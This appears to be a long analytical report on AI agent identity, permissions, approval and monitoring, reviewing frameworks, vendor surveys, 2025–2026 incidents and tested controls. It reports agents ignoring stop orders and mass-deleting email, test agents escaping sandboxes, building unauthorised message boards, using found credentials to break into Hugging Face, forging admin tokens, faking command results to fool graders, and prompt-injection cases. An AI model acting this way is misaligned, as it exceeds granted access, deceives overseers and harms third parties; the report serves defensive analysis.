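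The argument against frequent approval is consent fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them because there are so many. If the expense agent sends Alice 200 requests a day and she takes ten seconds to read each one, she spends 33 minutes on them and will soon start clicking faster. NIST adds that this undermines the accountability that approval was supposed to provide. The log shows that Alice authorized the payment, although she never considered it, so she can be worse off than if she had never clicked. Otsuka and colleagues also doubt that sending approvals to a person's phone can keep up with autonomous agents.

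The proposals for better approval try to make requests rarer or clearer:

- NIST mentions approved "flight plans", in which a person agrees to a set of actions in advance. Alice could approve the Lisbon trip as a whole, with its dates and budget.
- The Box Commons would let agents with a higher safety certification ask less often. This would reward good agents, but it would also reduce supervision on the strength of a certificate.
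- SpruceID wants each request for extra permission to make sense on its own, so that someone can judge it hours later. It would also let another agent approve requests if a person has authorized it to do so. That cuts the number of clicks, but a second model might fall for the same planted text.

Approval also needs enforcement outside the model. Astral describes how Meta's director of AI alignment told an agent with full access to her email to confirm before acting. The agent lost the instruction when it shortened its own working memory during the task, then deleted hundreds of messages. It ignored her typed orders to stop, and she had to disconnect the machine. Consent fatigue was not the cause, because the agent never asked for approval. If the mail service had required her approval before a mass deletion, losing the instruction would not have mattered.

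The frameworks' positions are compatible if companies require approval only for a few costly or irreversible actions and have the service enforce that requirement. The expense agent might then ask Alice for approval before each of four purchases a day, and she would spend less than a minute in total on the requests.

### Are permissions enough when an agent is hijacked?

SpruceID defends narrow permissions with a comparison to face recognition. Designers of those systems expect people to hold up photographs and masks, so they try to detect the trick and also limit what a successful one can achieve. Companies should likewise assume that some planted instructions will work, use narrow permissions to limit the damage, and use monitoring to alert a person to odd behaviour. Kalyanasundaram gives the example of a May 2025 demonstration in which researchers planted text on the software platform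 GitHub and got an AI assistant to leak private code. Narrow, single-purpose tokens would have limited the harm even though the planted text worked.

Permissions also have the advantage that software can check them. Astral calls a limit the system enforces "hard topology" and an instruction the agent is supposed to follow "soft topology". An auditor can find out whether a token opens the mail server, but deciding whether the agent is following the spirit of its instructions takes interpretation.

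A reader commenting on NIST's post objects that permissions control what an agent can reach, not what it does within that reach. Suppose Alice's agent books a hotel in Lisbon on the right dates and within budget, but picks it over better hotels because of hidden text on the hotel's web page. The agent has stayed within its permissions and served its declared purpose, but Alice has been cheated out of a better room.

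Combinations of tools cause another problem. Astral cites an experiment on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, in which chains of individually harmless tool calls completed dangerous operations more than 90% of the time. The best defence reduced that rate by only about 29%. Writing rules for combinations is hard because ten tools require only ten individual permissions but form 90 ordered pairs and 720 ordered triples of different tools.

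The Box Commons concludes that identity should include proof of safe behaviour. An independent auditor would test the agent, and a service would check the resulting certificate along with the agent's ordinary credentials. An agent could be allowed to read a customer's financial records but have no certificate for giving investment advice. The Box Commons, which is developing such certificates itself, notes that some insurers already want outside verification before they cover an AI system.

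A certificate would not show that an agent had been hijacked, because it describes how the agent behaved during the test. The Box Commons allows for gradual change by making certificates expire, but planted text can redirect an agent seconds after it passes an audit. Otsuka and colleagues make the same objection to any one-time assessment, since a model's behaviour depends on its instructions and on what it has just read.

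Two methods check behaviour while the agent works. With a policy language called MAPL, a company can state which tools an agent may use, in what order and under what conditions, and a program in front of each tool blocks anything else. For example, a rule could forbid the agent to send outside email after it has opened Alice's diary. With Agent Behavioral Contracts, the agent's identity record includes a list of what it must and must not do, and a violation can shut the agent down. Neither method would stop the agent from booking the dishonest hotel for Alice, because no rule forbids that booking.

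Companies can also give the agent fewer choices. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 128 papers on attacks and defences, describes a general trade-off between flexibility and security. If programmers fix the order in which the expense agent works, planted text can influence fewer decisions, but the agent will handle an unusual trip less well.

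The defenders of permissions are right to start with them, because a fixed limit works whatever the model has read. A company can also write a purpose into a permission if the purpose is specific, such as booking one flight to Lisbon for less than €600. None of these proposals shows how to prove that the model's reasons are honest.

### How do these results compare with the April 2026 survey?

Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources and found five gaps that, in their view, no current technology or regulation closes. They graded only three of the frameworks in the table: the OpenID Foundation's white paper, OWASP's list for agents and NIST's work, which then consisted of the concept paper. They also used a stricter test than the table does, because they asked whether a company could put the document into practice, while the table records whether a framework deals with a point. This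 is why OWASP's list for agents gets three full marks in the table although they called it merely directional.

Two of their gaps match the weak columns. The first is that no system can verify an agent's intent. Even if a secure chip proves that the agent's code is unchanged and a cryptographic proof shows that it had access to a database, planted text can still direct it to steal the data. The second is delegation over several hops. In April, no deployed protocol could prove which person had authorized an action at the third or fourth hop. Several drafts have since taken up the problem, but none is a finished standard.

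A third gap, agent identity integrity, is less visible in the table. A framework can earn a full mark for own identity without preventing copies. If hotels and travel agents' software rate each other, for example, a supplier running 300 copies of an agent under a single credential could have all 300 submit ratings. Otsuka and colleagues suggest tying each credential to one secure piece of hardware, but concede that an attacker can replicate such hardware across machines.

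The fourth gap is that most frameworks recommend a register without discussing the effect of strict rules. If a company blocks every unregistered agent, employees with useful agents and no time for paperwork may run them outside the company's systems, where nobody logs anything. Otsuka and colleagues call this a structural problem, since any rule strict enough to exclude untrustworthy agents will also exclude some legitimate ones. A commenter from the company Atsign, responding to NIST's post, suggests that people fall into bad habits because those are the fastest way to get an agent working, and that guidance will not change this unless the safe method is also the easiest.

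Otsuka and colleagues say that more engineering alone cannot close the gaps. That is convincing for intent, where nobody knows what a proof would look like, but less so for the other gaps, because several of their research proposals are engineering tasks, such as simpler registration for small companies and tokens whose permissions can only shrink.

The last gap Otsuka and colleagues identify is the overhead of all this checking, which gets little attention in the frameworks. If every agent in a group verifies every other, *n* agents need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 mutual checks, which is 45 for ten agents and 499,500 for a thousand. Few companies would connect their agents that densely, and Alice's expense agent deals with only a handful of services. But they found no baseline measurements of verification overhead for a large fleet of agents, so a company that follows the advice to check identity at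 every request cannot yet look up how much to expect.

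## What do the surveys cited for these frameworks show?

Many of the figures people quote to show that agent identity is urgent come from surveys. The Cloud Security Alliance has run surveys for Strata and Oasis, which its draft governance framework draws on, and others for Aembit, Token Security and Zenity. Gravitee (2026) commissioned its own. All six sponsors sell products that secure or manage agents and their identities.

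| Sponsor | When | Respondents | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strata | September–October 2025 | 285 | Confidence that current IAM can manage agent identities | 18% highly confident |
| Oasis | Published 2026 | 383 | Documented and formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities | 78% have none |
| Aembit | January 2026 | 228 | How clearly they can tell agents' actions from people's | 32% "very clearly" |
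| Token Security | January 2026 | 418 | Discovery of previously unknown agents in the past year | 82% found some |
| Zenity | September and November 2025 | 445 | A security incident involving an AI agent in the past year | 47% had one |
| Gravitee | December 2025 | 750 | A security or data privacy incident related to agents in the past year, "experienced or suspected" | 88% had one |

The sponsors of the Strata, Aembit, Token and Zenity surveys helped write the questionnaires, and the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers from IT and security professionals. According to Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026), the research company Opinion Matters surveyed technology chiefs, engineering vice-presidents and heads of platform at US and UK firms with at least 250 employees.

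### Headlines and answers

Of the surveys cited, Aembit's has the headline that differs most from respondents' answers. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that 68% of organizations can't clearly distinguish human from agent activity. The full report, Baron (2026), *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, shows that 32% chose "very clearly" and that the 68% is everyone else. It would include a respondent who can usually tell Alice's requests from her expense agent's. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to their context or initiator, although only 25% agreed strongly.

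In the survey behind the Token release, the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), 82% of respondents reported discovering previously unknown agents during the past year. The title instead says that enterprises have unknown agents now. The survey also found that 68% had high confidence in their visibility into agents, and the Alliance says the two results contradict each other. At least half of the respondents must have given both answers, since 82 + 68 − 100 = 50. But a company that searched for agents, found Dana's forgotten one and registered it has good reason to be more confident than before. The contradiction is stronger for the 41% who discovered unknown agents more than once.

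Other surveys give quite different numbers. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, 47% of security chiefs were confident that they could identify all their agents. ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident"* describes a ServiceNow poll in which 24% of respondents had found unregistered agents running in production, far fewer than Token's 82%. ServiceNow's question was narrower, because an unknown agent on an employee's laptop might not count as "in production".

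The Strata and Oasis results also depend on the cutoffs the Cloud Security Alliance chose. Its *Enterprises Are in a "Time-to-Trust" Phase* (2026) calls confidence in IAM low, but another 35% of Strata's respondents were moderately confident, so just over half had at least moderate confidence. The Alliance's Oasis figure counts a company as having no policy if its written policy has not been formally adopted. Requiring formal adoption can make a large difference. In the Zenity survey, 50% had at least partly documented their policies on the use of agents, but only 31% had formally adopted one, according to the Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026).

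Traceability best shows the effect of strict wording because four surveys covered it. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports one of them, and *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (DIGIT, 2026) summarizes another, Gravitee's newer survey of 900 technology leaders.

| What respondents said they could do | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Trace an agent's actions to their context or initiator ("somewhat" or "strongly" agree) | 69% | Aembit |
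| Audit every agent action | 49% | Reported by Zorz |
| Reliably trace agent actions to a human or system across all environments | 28% | Strata |
| Comprehensively reconstruct an agent's actions from 30 days earlier | about 12% | Gravitee, November 2026 |

The surveys support conflicting claims about whether companies can trace their agents. Differences in question wording may not explain all of the variation, because the samples differ too.

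### Why do the incident rates differ so much?

In Zenity's survey, 47% of organizations reported an agent incident in the past year, compared with 65% in Token's and 88% in Gravitee's. For a random sample of *n* respondents, of whom a share *p* give a certain answer, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For Zenity, with 445 respondents, that is 1.96 × √(0.47 × 0.53/445), or 4.6 percentage points, for a range of roughly 42% to 52%. The same formula gives 60% to 70% for Token and 86% to 90% for Gravitee. These ranges don't overlap, so chance alone cannot explain the differences. The formula assumes a random sample, which the Alliance does not claim to have, so it leaves out any error from who chose to answer.

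Timing doesn't explain the differences between the survey results either. Gravitee did its fieldwork between Zenity's and Token's, so if incidents had risen steadily, its result would have fallen between theirs.

Wording probably explains much of the gap. If someone in finance suspects that the expense agent leaked the chief executive's travel dates but can't confirm it from the logs, Gravitee's "experienced or suspected" covers the case. The Alliance describes Zenity's 47% as "a security incident involving an AI agent", which doesn't require confirmation, so some respondents would include the case and others would leave it out.

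Three other surveys show how much looser counting can raise the figure within a single sample. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey that the research firm EMA conducted for the security company Cequence. The other two are *77% of Organizations Experienced Agentic AI-Related Security Incidents in the Past Year* (2026), from the email-security company IRONSCALES, and *The agent security gap*, from the technology news outlet VentureBeat.

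| Survey | Respondents | Strict count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat, June 2026 | 107 | 18% had a confirmed incident | 54% including near-misses |
| EMA, September 2026 | 202 | 29% saw an agent act out of scope with measurable impact | 65% including near-misses |
| IRONSCALES, October 2026 | 501 | 57% had a confirmed incident | 77% including unconfirmed ones |

If unconfirmed cases added as much to Gravitee's result as to IRONSCALES's, removing them would lower the 88% to 68%, close to Token's figure. Gravitee's November survey also supports a lower figure. According to DIGIT, 52% of respondents had "experienced" a security or privacy incident, with no mention of suspected ones. Incidents probably did not become much rarer in a year when the share of organizations with more than 150 agents more than doubled. However, 58% in the same survey said they had revoked an agent's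 access during a live security incident, more than the 52% who had an agent incident in the past year. Some of those incidents may have been older, or may not have started with an agent.

Token's respondents reported "AI agent-related incidents", which need not involve security. If the expense agent books fifty people into the wrong hotel, the company has had an agent-related incident but arguably not a security incident. Operational disruption was one of the harms respondents could report. A week after the release, the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) described the same 65% as having had "an AI agent security incident".

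The Zenity survey also covered scope violations, in which an agent goes beyond its intended task or access. Only 8% of respondents said this never happens. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that should only suggest suppliers but emails one to ask for a quote. A respondent could reasonably call that an incident or ignore it.

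Finally, the surveys reached different organizations. Gravitee's respondents all worked at firms with at least 250 employees, whereas the Alliance's came from organizations of various sizes. In VentureBeat's survey, the rate of incidents and near-misses was 49% at companies with 101 to 1,000 employees and 63% at larger ones. The results also depend on how many respondents have agents. In the Aembit survey, 18% reported no use of agents, and in NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026*, a 2025 survey of 160 security leaders, 46% had not started with them. If 65% of the organizations with agents had an incident, and 28% of a sample had no agents, the incident rate for the whole sample would be 0.65 × 0.72, or 47%. That could explain the gap between Token's figure and Zenity's, although the Alliance's releases don't give the share without agents in either sample.

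Nobody can tell how much of the 41-point gap between the Zenity and Gravitee figures comes from each of these causes. That would take an experiment in which a pollster randomly split one sample in half and gave each half a different wording.

Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), supported by the data-security company Rubrik, found a still higher rate, with 98% of organizations having had a "disruptive agent-related incident". Because nearly all organizations had one, the figure is of little use for identifying which are at risk.

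### A survey without a vendor sponsor

VentureBeat names no vendor as a sponsor of its survey, and it acknowledges that its sample is small, self-selected and tilted towards mid-sized companies. Its 18% figure for confirmed incidents is well below any of the vendors' headline figures. But VentureBeat, like the vendors, put a larger number in its headline, the broader 54%.

Its results on identity resemble the vendors'. Only 32% of respondents said that every agent had its own managed identity, and 69% had some agents that shared credentials. In the Aembit survey, which allowed several answers, 36% of organizations gave agents dedicated identities, 43% used shared service accounts and 31% let agents run under a person's identity. In Gravitee's November survey, 17% gave every agent its own identity. EMA's survey is the exception, with 54.5% enforcing unique identities for agents.

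Surveys are best suited to collecting figures like these. Someone who set up the expense agent knows whether it has its own login, and someone who runs the company's identity systems knows whether there is a policy for removing old agents. Answers about perceptions are also useful if readers treat them as perceptions. In the Aembit survey, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. This shows that practitioners recognize the problem the frameworks describe, but it doesn't measure how much access agents have.

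Answers to even simple questions can be inconsistent, however. In VentureBeat's survey, 32% of companies, or about 34, said every agent has its own identity, but only 22 of them reported no sharing of credentials. The other dozen or so seem to have also said that some agents share an identity.

### How often does harm occur?

A survey of incidents misses those that nobody noticed and may include false alarms, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the survey's figure. A company with poor logs may honestly report no incidents. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026), on a 1Password survey, quotes an administrator whose company did not learn that an agent was using an expired credential until its systems went down.

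The share of organizations with at least one incident also depends on how many agents each one runs. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of causing an incident in a given year, a company with *n* agents has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of at least one, which is about 10% for ten agents and 78% for 150. As companies add agents, the survey figure rises even if each agent is as safe as before.

It also doesn't show how serious the incidents were. In the Token survey, 61% reported data exposure, 43% operational disruption and 35% financial losses. According to The Paypers, these are shares of the organizations that had an incident, so data exposure affected about 40% of the whole sample (0.61 × 0.65). The Alliance adds that none of these organizations reported "zero material business impact". That is surprising because near-misses were twice as common as confirmed incidents in VentureBeat's survey.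 Either Token's respondents counted only incidents that did damage, or the answer options made it hard to report no impact.

Asking what share of incidents involved agents is more informative than asking whether any did. The security company Trellix surveyed 600 security chiefs, and 95% reported that an agent or other autonomous system was linked to an insider incident at their company, meaning one that involves a person or system with legitimate access. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) notes that this figure doesn't show how many of the incidents were serious. Trellix also asked about causes, and on average respondents attributed 43% of insider incidents to careless employees and other trusted users, 29% to deliberate abuse by such users, and 28% to AI or autonomous systems.

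### Do companies with better identity controls have fewer incidents?

VentureBeat has the most direct figures on whether companies whose agents share credentials have more incidents. Of the 74 companies where agents shared credentials, 47 (63.5%) had an incident or near-miss in the past year, compared with 9 (40.9%) of the 22 where every agent had its own identity. The difference is 22.6 points, but the groups are small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 46 points. VentureBeat calls this an association, not proof of causation. The number of agents could explain part of the difference, since a company with only five can easily give each one an identity and also has fewer that could go wrong.

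Gravitee's November survey suggests the opposite relation. According to DIGIT, financial firms had comparatively strong security controls and also the highest incident rate, at 66%. These firms may attract more attackers, run more agents or detect more of their incidents. Neither survey followed companies before and after they introduced a control, so neither can separate the control's effect from other differences between companies that adopt it and those that don't.

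## Would the recommended controls have prevented known incidents?

Unlike a survey, an investigation of a single break-in can show which credential the attacker used and what it gave access to. Those details make it possible to ask what a recommended control would have changed. Investigators, companies and officials have described five incidents from 2025 and 2026 in enough detail to attempt this, although the account of one is thin.

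Identity controls help most when a person steals a credential and uses it. They help less when an agent comes across a credential that nobody gave it, because in the best-documented case the agents also exploited software flaws. When an agent misuses access that its operator gave it, the only identity control that helps much is giving it less access.

| Incident | Kind | Reported weakness | Control that addresses it | Likely effect (inference) |
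|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Stolen credentials | Stolen tokens opened customers' databases | Tokens tied to a private key, narrower permissions | Stopped if the thief had no keys, otherwise limited |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agents using credentials they found | Users' tokens lay exposed online | Short-lived tokens tied to a key, narrower permissions | Delayed and limited |
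| OpenAI's package service, May to July 2026 | Agents misusing access their operator gave them | Many agents shared one credential | A separate identity for each agent | Little difference to the misuse, easier tracing |
| PocketOS, May 2026 | Agent misusing access its operator gave it | Blanket permission to delete | Least privilege, approval that the service enforces | Stopped |
| Medicare statistics portal, June 2026 | None of these | A software flaw, with no login needed | None | No difference |
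| Spanish notification, September 2026 | Unclear | Not public | Unclear | Unknown |

The Hugging Face incident has two rows because the agents misused access at OpenAI before they broke in elsewhere. The weaknesses come from published accounts, but the last column is inference because none of them estimates what the frameworks' identity controls would have changed.

### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

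Drift is a website chatbot that companies connect to their customer records, for example in Salesforce. It held OAuth tokens for these connections, and in August 2025 somebody stole them. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), based on an investigation for Google, reports that the thief exported large volumes of data from companies' Salesforce systems between 8 August and at least 18 August, then searched it for passwords and cloud access keys. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* puts the number of affected Salesloft customers at up to 700.

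The connections Google traced came from rented servers and the anonymity network Tor, so the tokens probably worked for anyone who held them. DPoP would have stopped a thief who had copied only the tokens, but not one who also had access to the private keys, and Google's account does not explain how the tokens were stolen.

Short token lifetimes alone would probably have done less, because a refresh token lets a program get new access tokens without asking the user again. A thief who has one can keep access past a one-hour limit. Salesloft and Salesforce had to revoke Drift's refresh tokens as well as its access tokens, which they did on 20 August, two days after the last date Google gives for the theft.

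Narrow permissions limited one part of the theft. On 9 August the thief used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues write that the thief could reach only the accounts that someone had connected to Drift, not others in the same company. The Salesforce tokens opened much more, including user lists, sales records and support cases. A company whose chatbot only had to recognize returning visitors could have withheld the support cases, which would have kept any passwords in them out of the thief's reach.

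Drift's separate login also helped afterwards. The thief deleted traces of some queries, but the logs survived, and Google could tell companies to look for unusual activity by the Drift user.

Google's account does not mention an AI agent choosing any of the steps. The case is still relevant because an agent that serves hundreds of companies has to hold the same kind of token for each of them.

### Credentials that agents found at Hugging Face

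In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access, and some of their tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's technical report says that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Many agents looked for ways to cheat instead of solving their tasks.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board they had built without permission, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. According to OpenAI, these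 were 14 credentials that belonged to Hugging Face users and were in a public dataset. Between 11 and 13 July the agents used such credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to get into its production systems, where they collected more credentials.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, but they did much less harm to customers. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to be related to the test, according to the company's own reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

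Short-lived tokens would probably have made it harder for the agents to get started. If the 14 tokens had expired before the agent found them, or had needed a private key, the agents would have had to get an account some other way. They tried to register accounts, and Wijk and colleagues report OpenAI's statement that it has seen no sign they succeeded. I would still expect the control to delay the agents more than stop them. Agents in an unrelated OpenAI run had already found six exposed Hugging Face tokens in May, so leaked tokens were not hard to find, and these agents rarely gave up.

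Inside Hugging Face, account permissions affected how far the agents got. One agent obtained a server's temporary credentials and could read information about that server, but the system denied its requests for the rest. Another agent used a different server's account to read a secret belonging to the company's access management tool, which gave it administrator-level access to a whole cluster of machines. The first account had roughly the rights it needed. Least privilege would have closed the second route by preventing that server's account from reading the secret.

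Short credential lifetimes also don't stop an attacker who can issue new credentials. On 19 July, in a separate episode inside OpenAI, agents recovered the key that the company's package service uses to sign its tokens, which let them make themselves administrators at any time. A company that replaces permanent keys with short-lived tokens therefore has to protect the signing key better than it protected the old keys.

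### Access that the operator had granted

Those agents had started with legitimate access. OpenAI had given many agents one shared credential for Artifactory, a service it runs to supply its research agents with software packages. In May 2026, agents began to leave each other notes there. According to OpenAI, they used the shared credential and did not exploit a flaw. In late June, agents used the same credential and a flaw to gain administrator rights.

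OpenAI then made a change that comes close to a test of such controls. On 5 and 6 July it removed the shared credential from new research workloads and blocked the paths that the agents had misused. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new message board. Wijk and colleagues explain that posting required only the minimal permissions an agent needs to install packages, because the service does not keep its users' activity apart.

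However, removing a shared credential does not give each agent its own. OpenAI's timeline for the following days mentions anonymous tokens valid for a year, the opposite of what the frameworks recommend. Individual identities alone would have linked each note to an agent. The service could also have used them to hide each agent's files from the others, but only if someone had configured it to.

The deletion of PocketOS's production database, which IT Brew reported, is closer to what an ordinary company might face. It probably would not have happened if the company had withheld the right to delete live data, or if the database service had required a person to confirm deletions. Giving the agent its own identity would only have made the log clearer. This assessment depends on the chief executive's account of what the agent was allowed to do. An agent that cleans up test data needs to delete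 things, so a company would have to keep its test and live systems apart, which is the eighth entry on OWASP's older list.

### A break-in that needed no login

On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for a test. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, it turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by the government agency Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team told the agency by email that the model had made the server carry out instructions "without a private account or password". The agent read parts of the program files and settings, and OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patient records.

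Repairing the flaw would have stopped this, but no recommended identity control would have, because the portal did not require identification and anyone could exploit the flaw. A gateway that permits only listed addresses, which the October guidance recommends for labs, might not have helped either, because a list drawn up for research on medical spending would plausibly include an official statistics site. The failed attempt at the health institute was a better opportunity, since someone watching the agent could have stopped it there.

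### What Spain's data protection agency received

Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, reported in September 2026 that it had received its first notification of a breach allegedly carried out with an AI agent. According to Infobae's *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos analiza un posible ataque ejecutado* (2026), the agent looked for flaws, logged in, and then used a vulnerability to change personal data and view other people's invoices. This account comes from the affected organization, and the agency has not yet analysed it.

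The public accounts don't include how the agent logged in, so it's unclear which control would apply. If it used a leaked password, this was a case of stolen or found credentials. If it had registered as a customer, its login was legitimate and the fault was in the application, which let one customer see another's invoices.

Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* describes the agent as having gone rogue, but Infobae reports that a person chose the target and started the tool. The Biometric Update article presents proposals from GLEIF and the FIDO Alliance, including one under which every action would trace back to a real person. A criminal directing an agent has no reason to have it carry a credential that makes this possible. The credential would help only if the service turned away every caller without one, which would also exclude most of its human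 customers.

### How long did it take to learn who was responsible?

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| The agents got in | 11 July | 19 June |
| The victim noticed | By 13 July, when it cut them off | Only through OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI identified its own agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| The victim learned who was responsible | 20 July | 11 September |
| Days from break-in to that point | 9 | 84 |

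Hugging Face quickly recognised that an agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack driven "end to end" by an autonomous system and says the company did not know which model was behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI's announcement came five days later.

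At first, OpenAI did not know that its agents were involved either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Three days later, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). From the matching credentials, both companies learned that they were investigating the same break-in.

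Separate agent identities would probably not have shortened Hugging Face's search. The agents used other people's tokens, so the logs would have shown those people's names, whatever identity each agent held at OpenAI. An agent's own identity reaches the victim only if the agent presents it or sends its requests through an operator network that attaches it, and these agents had got around their operator's network.

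Inside OpenAI, individual identities would have made it easier to tell one agent's actions from another's, but this difficulty did not delay the response. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, staff had already traced suspicious activity to the test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Unusual identity-related activity on OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert that started the response on 19 July. This gives some support to Parnes's objection that the October guidance leaves identity out of its list of layers to monitor.

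OpenAI also estimates, in hindsight, that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

In the Medicare portal case, most of the 84 days passed before anyone noticed the breach. If OpenAI had signed its agents' requests, its name would have been in the portal's log from the first morning, but Services Australia had no reason to look. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's inquiry will examine why its systems missed the breach. OpenAI found it in a review of past test and training runs, then took another 29 days to write to the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". A better credential would not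 have shortened that delay, or the almost 36 hours that the email then sat unread in a mailbox for tip-offs from the public.

Investigators also need records that the agents can't change, which NIST's tenets call for. The clearest case for such records is the faked command results that Wijk and colleagues found in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all of them small-scale as far as they could tell. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors read, though the two statements may refer to different records. Either way, the agents were trying to deceive an automated grader, and an auditor who relied on the same transcripts would also have been misled.

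### How far can a few cases carry the argument?

In vendors' surveys, the share of organizations with an agent incident in a year ranges from 47% to 88%, but public accounts identify the credential involved in only five incidents. Those five are not typical, since two come from OpenAI's own tests, in which the agents lacked the safeguards of its public products.

Whoever discloses an incident also decides how much to disclose. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, and they state that they mentioned every redaction they thought important. They also write that their awareness that they might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in influenced some editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. IT Masters Mag's *AEPD confirma el primer ciberataque con AI en España* reports that,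 according to outside accounts, OpenAI's agents compromised more websites than OpenAI had admitted, and that Anthropic has disclosed four cases of its agents entering other organizations' systems.

Official notifications depend less on a company's willingness to publish, but they include only what the organization has found out. AEPD (2026) counted 4,494 breach notifications in the twelve months to June 2026, 518 of them in June. A single agent case alongside thousands of others could mean that agents rarely cause breaches, or equally that organizations seldom find out whether an agent was at the other end of the connection. The agency says that one notification does not establish a trend.

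Published incidents also lack a comparison group, because they include only cases where security failed. A company whose leaked token expired before anyone tried it has nothing to investigate and probably never finds out. Measuring what short-lived tokens prevent would require counting both short-lived and long-lived credentials that leaked and tracking what happened to each.

Finally, a verdict such as "stopped" assumes that the attacker would not have tried another route, but these agents did. On 6 July OpenAI brought its rebuilt package service back online, with the shared credential gone and the known flaw blocked. Less than two days later, its agents had reached the open internet again.

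## Have the recommended controls been tested?

Researchers have built a few of the recommended controls and tested them on small groups of agents. These prototypes block the requests they should and add little delay, but the tests use only attacks that the designers listed themselves. Scans of live servers show that many operators don't even require a login. Several other recommendations are supported only by a design argument, and for some, such as human approval, the frameworks cite no test.

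### Limiting which agents may make contact

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, built a system that controls which agents may contact each other. Each user proves to a central service, the Provider, that she is a real person, and then registers her agents there. For each agent she writes a contact policy, which lists who may contact it and how often. Suppose Alice's calendar agent wants to arrange the Lisbon meeting with the client's calendar agent:

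1. Alice's agent asks the Provider how to reach the client's agent. The client's policy allows Alice's agent ten one-time keys, so the Provider hands over the address and one key.
2. Alice's agent connects directly to the client's agent and presents the key. Each side combines it with a key of Alice's agent and arrives at the same secret.
3. The client's agent issues a token and encrypts it with that secret. The token is tied to Alice's agent and has an expiry time and a maximum number of requests, say ten.
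4. Alice's agent attaches the token to each request. When the token runs out, the agent has to ask the Provider for another key.

Ten keys that each allow ten requests limit the total to 100, even if someone hijacks Alice's agent, unless the client raises the limit. South's white paper left open who would count the requests. A SAGA token works with only one receiving agent, so that agent can do the counting, but Alice still has no single budget across several hotel chains.

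Syros and colleagues tried the system against eight kinds of hostile agent, and it refused seven. These included an agent with an expired token, one with a token issued to someone else, and one that tried to register copies of itself. The eighth held a valid token and could communicate until the token expired. A planted invitation would create the same situation. The seven refusals show that the checks work as specified, but they are weaker evidence about real attackers, because each refused agent broke a rule that the designers had already written a check for.

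The system's main drawback is the delay from trips to the Provider. For *m* requests and a limit of *Q* requests per token, the added time is (round trip + cryptography) × *m*/*Q*, with *m*/*Q* rounded up. The cryptography takes about 7 milliseconds. If a round trip takes 100 milliseconds, 100 requests take an extra 1.07 seconds with a limit of ten per token, and 10.7 seconds with a limit of one. A lower limit lets a thief make fewer requests with a stolen token, so each user has to weigh that protection against speed.

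In the actual tests, with agents in Asia and Europe and the Provider in the western United States, SAGA added 0.165 seconds per task. That was 0.6% of the 28 seconds two agents needed for an expense report, and a smaller share of the time for two longer tasks. The agents completed all three tasks. These tests used too few agents to provide the measurements for large fleets that Otsuka and colleagues found missing.

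SAGA's guarantees also depend on an honest Provider. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) reports that a Provider hardened against insiders kept about 95% of its throughput with monitoring, 85% with outside audits and 1% with full protection.

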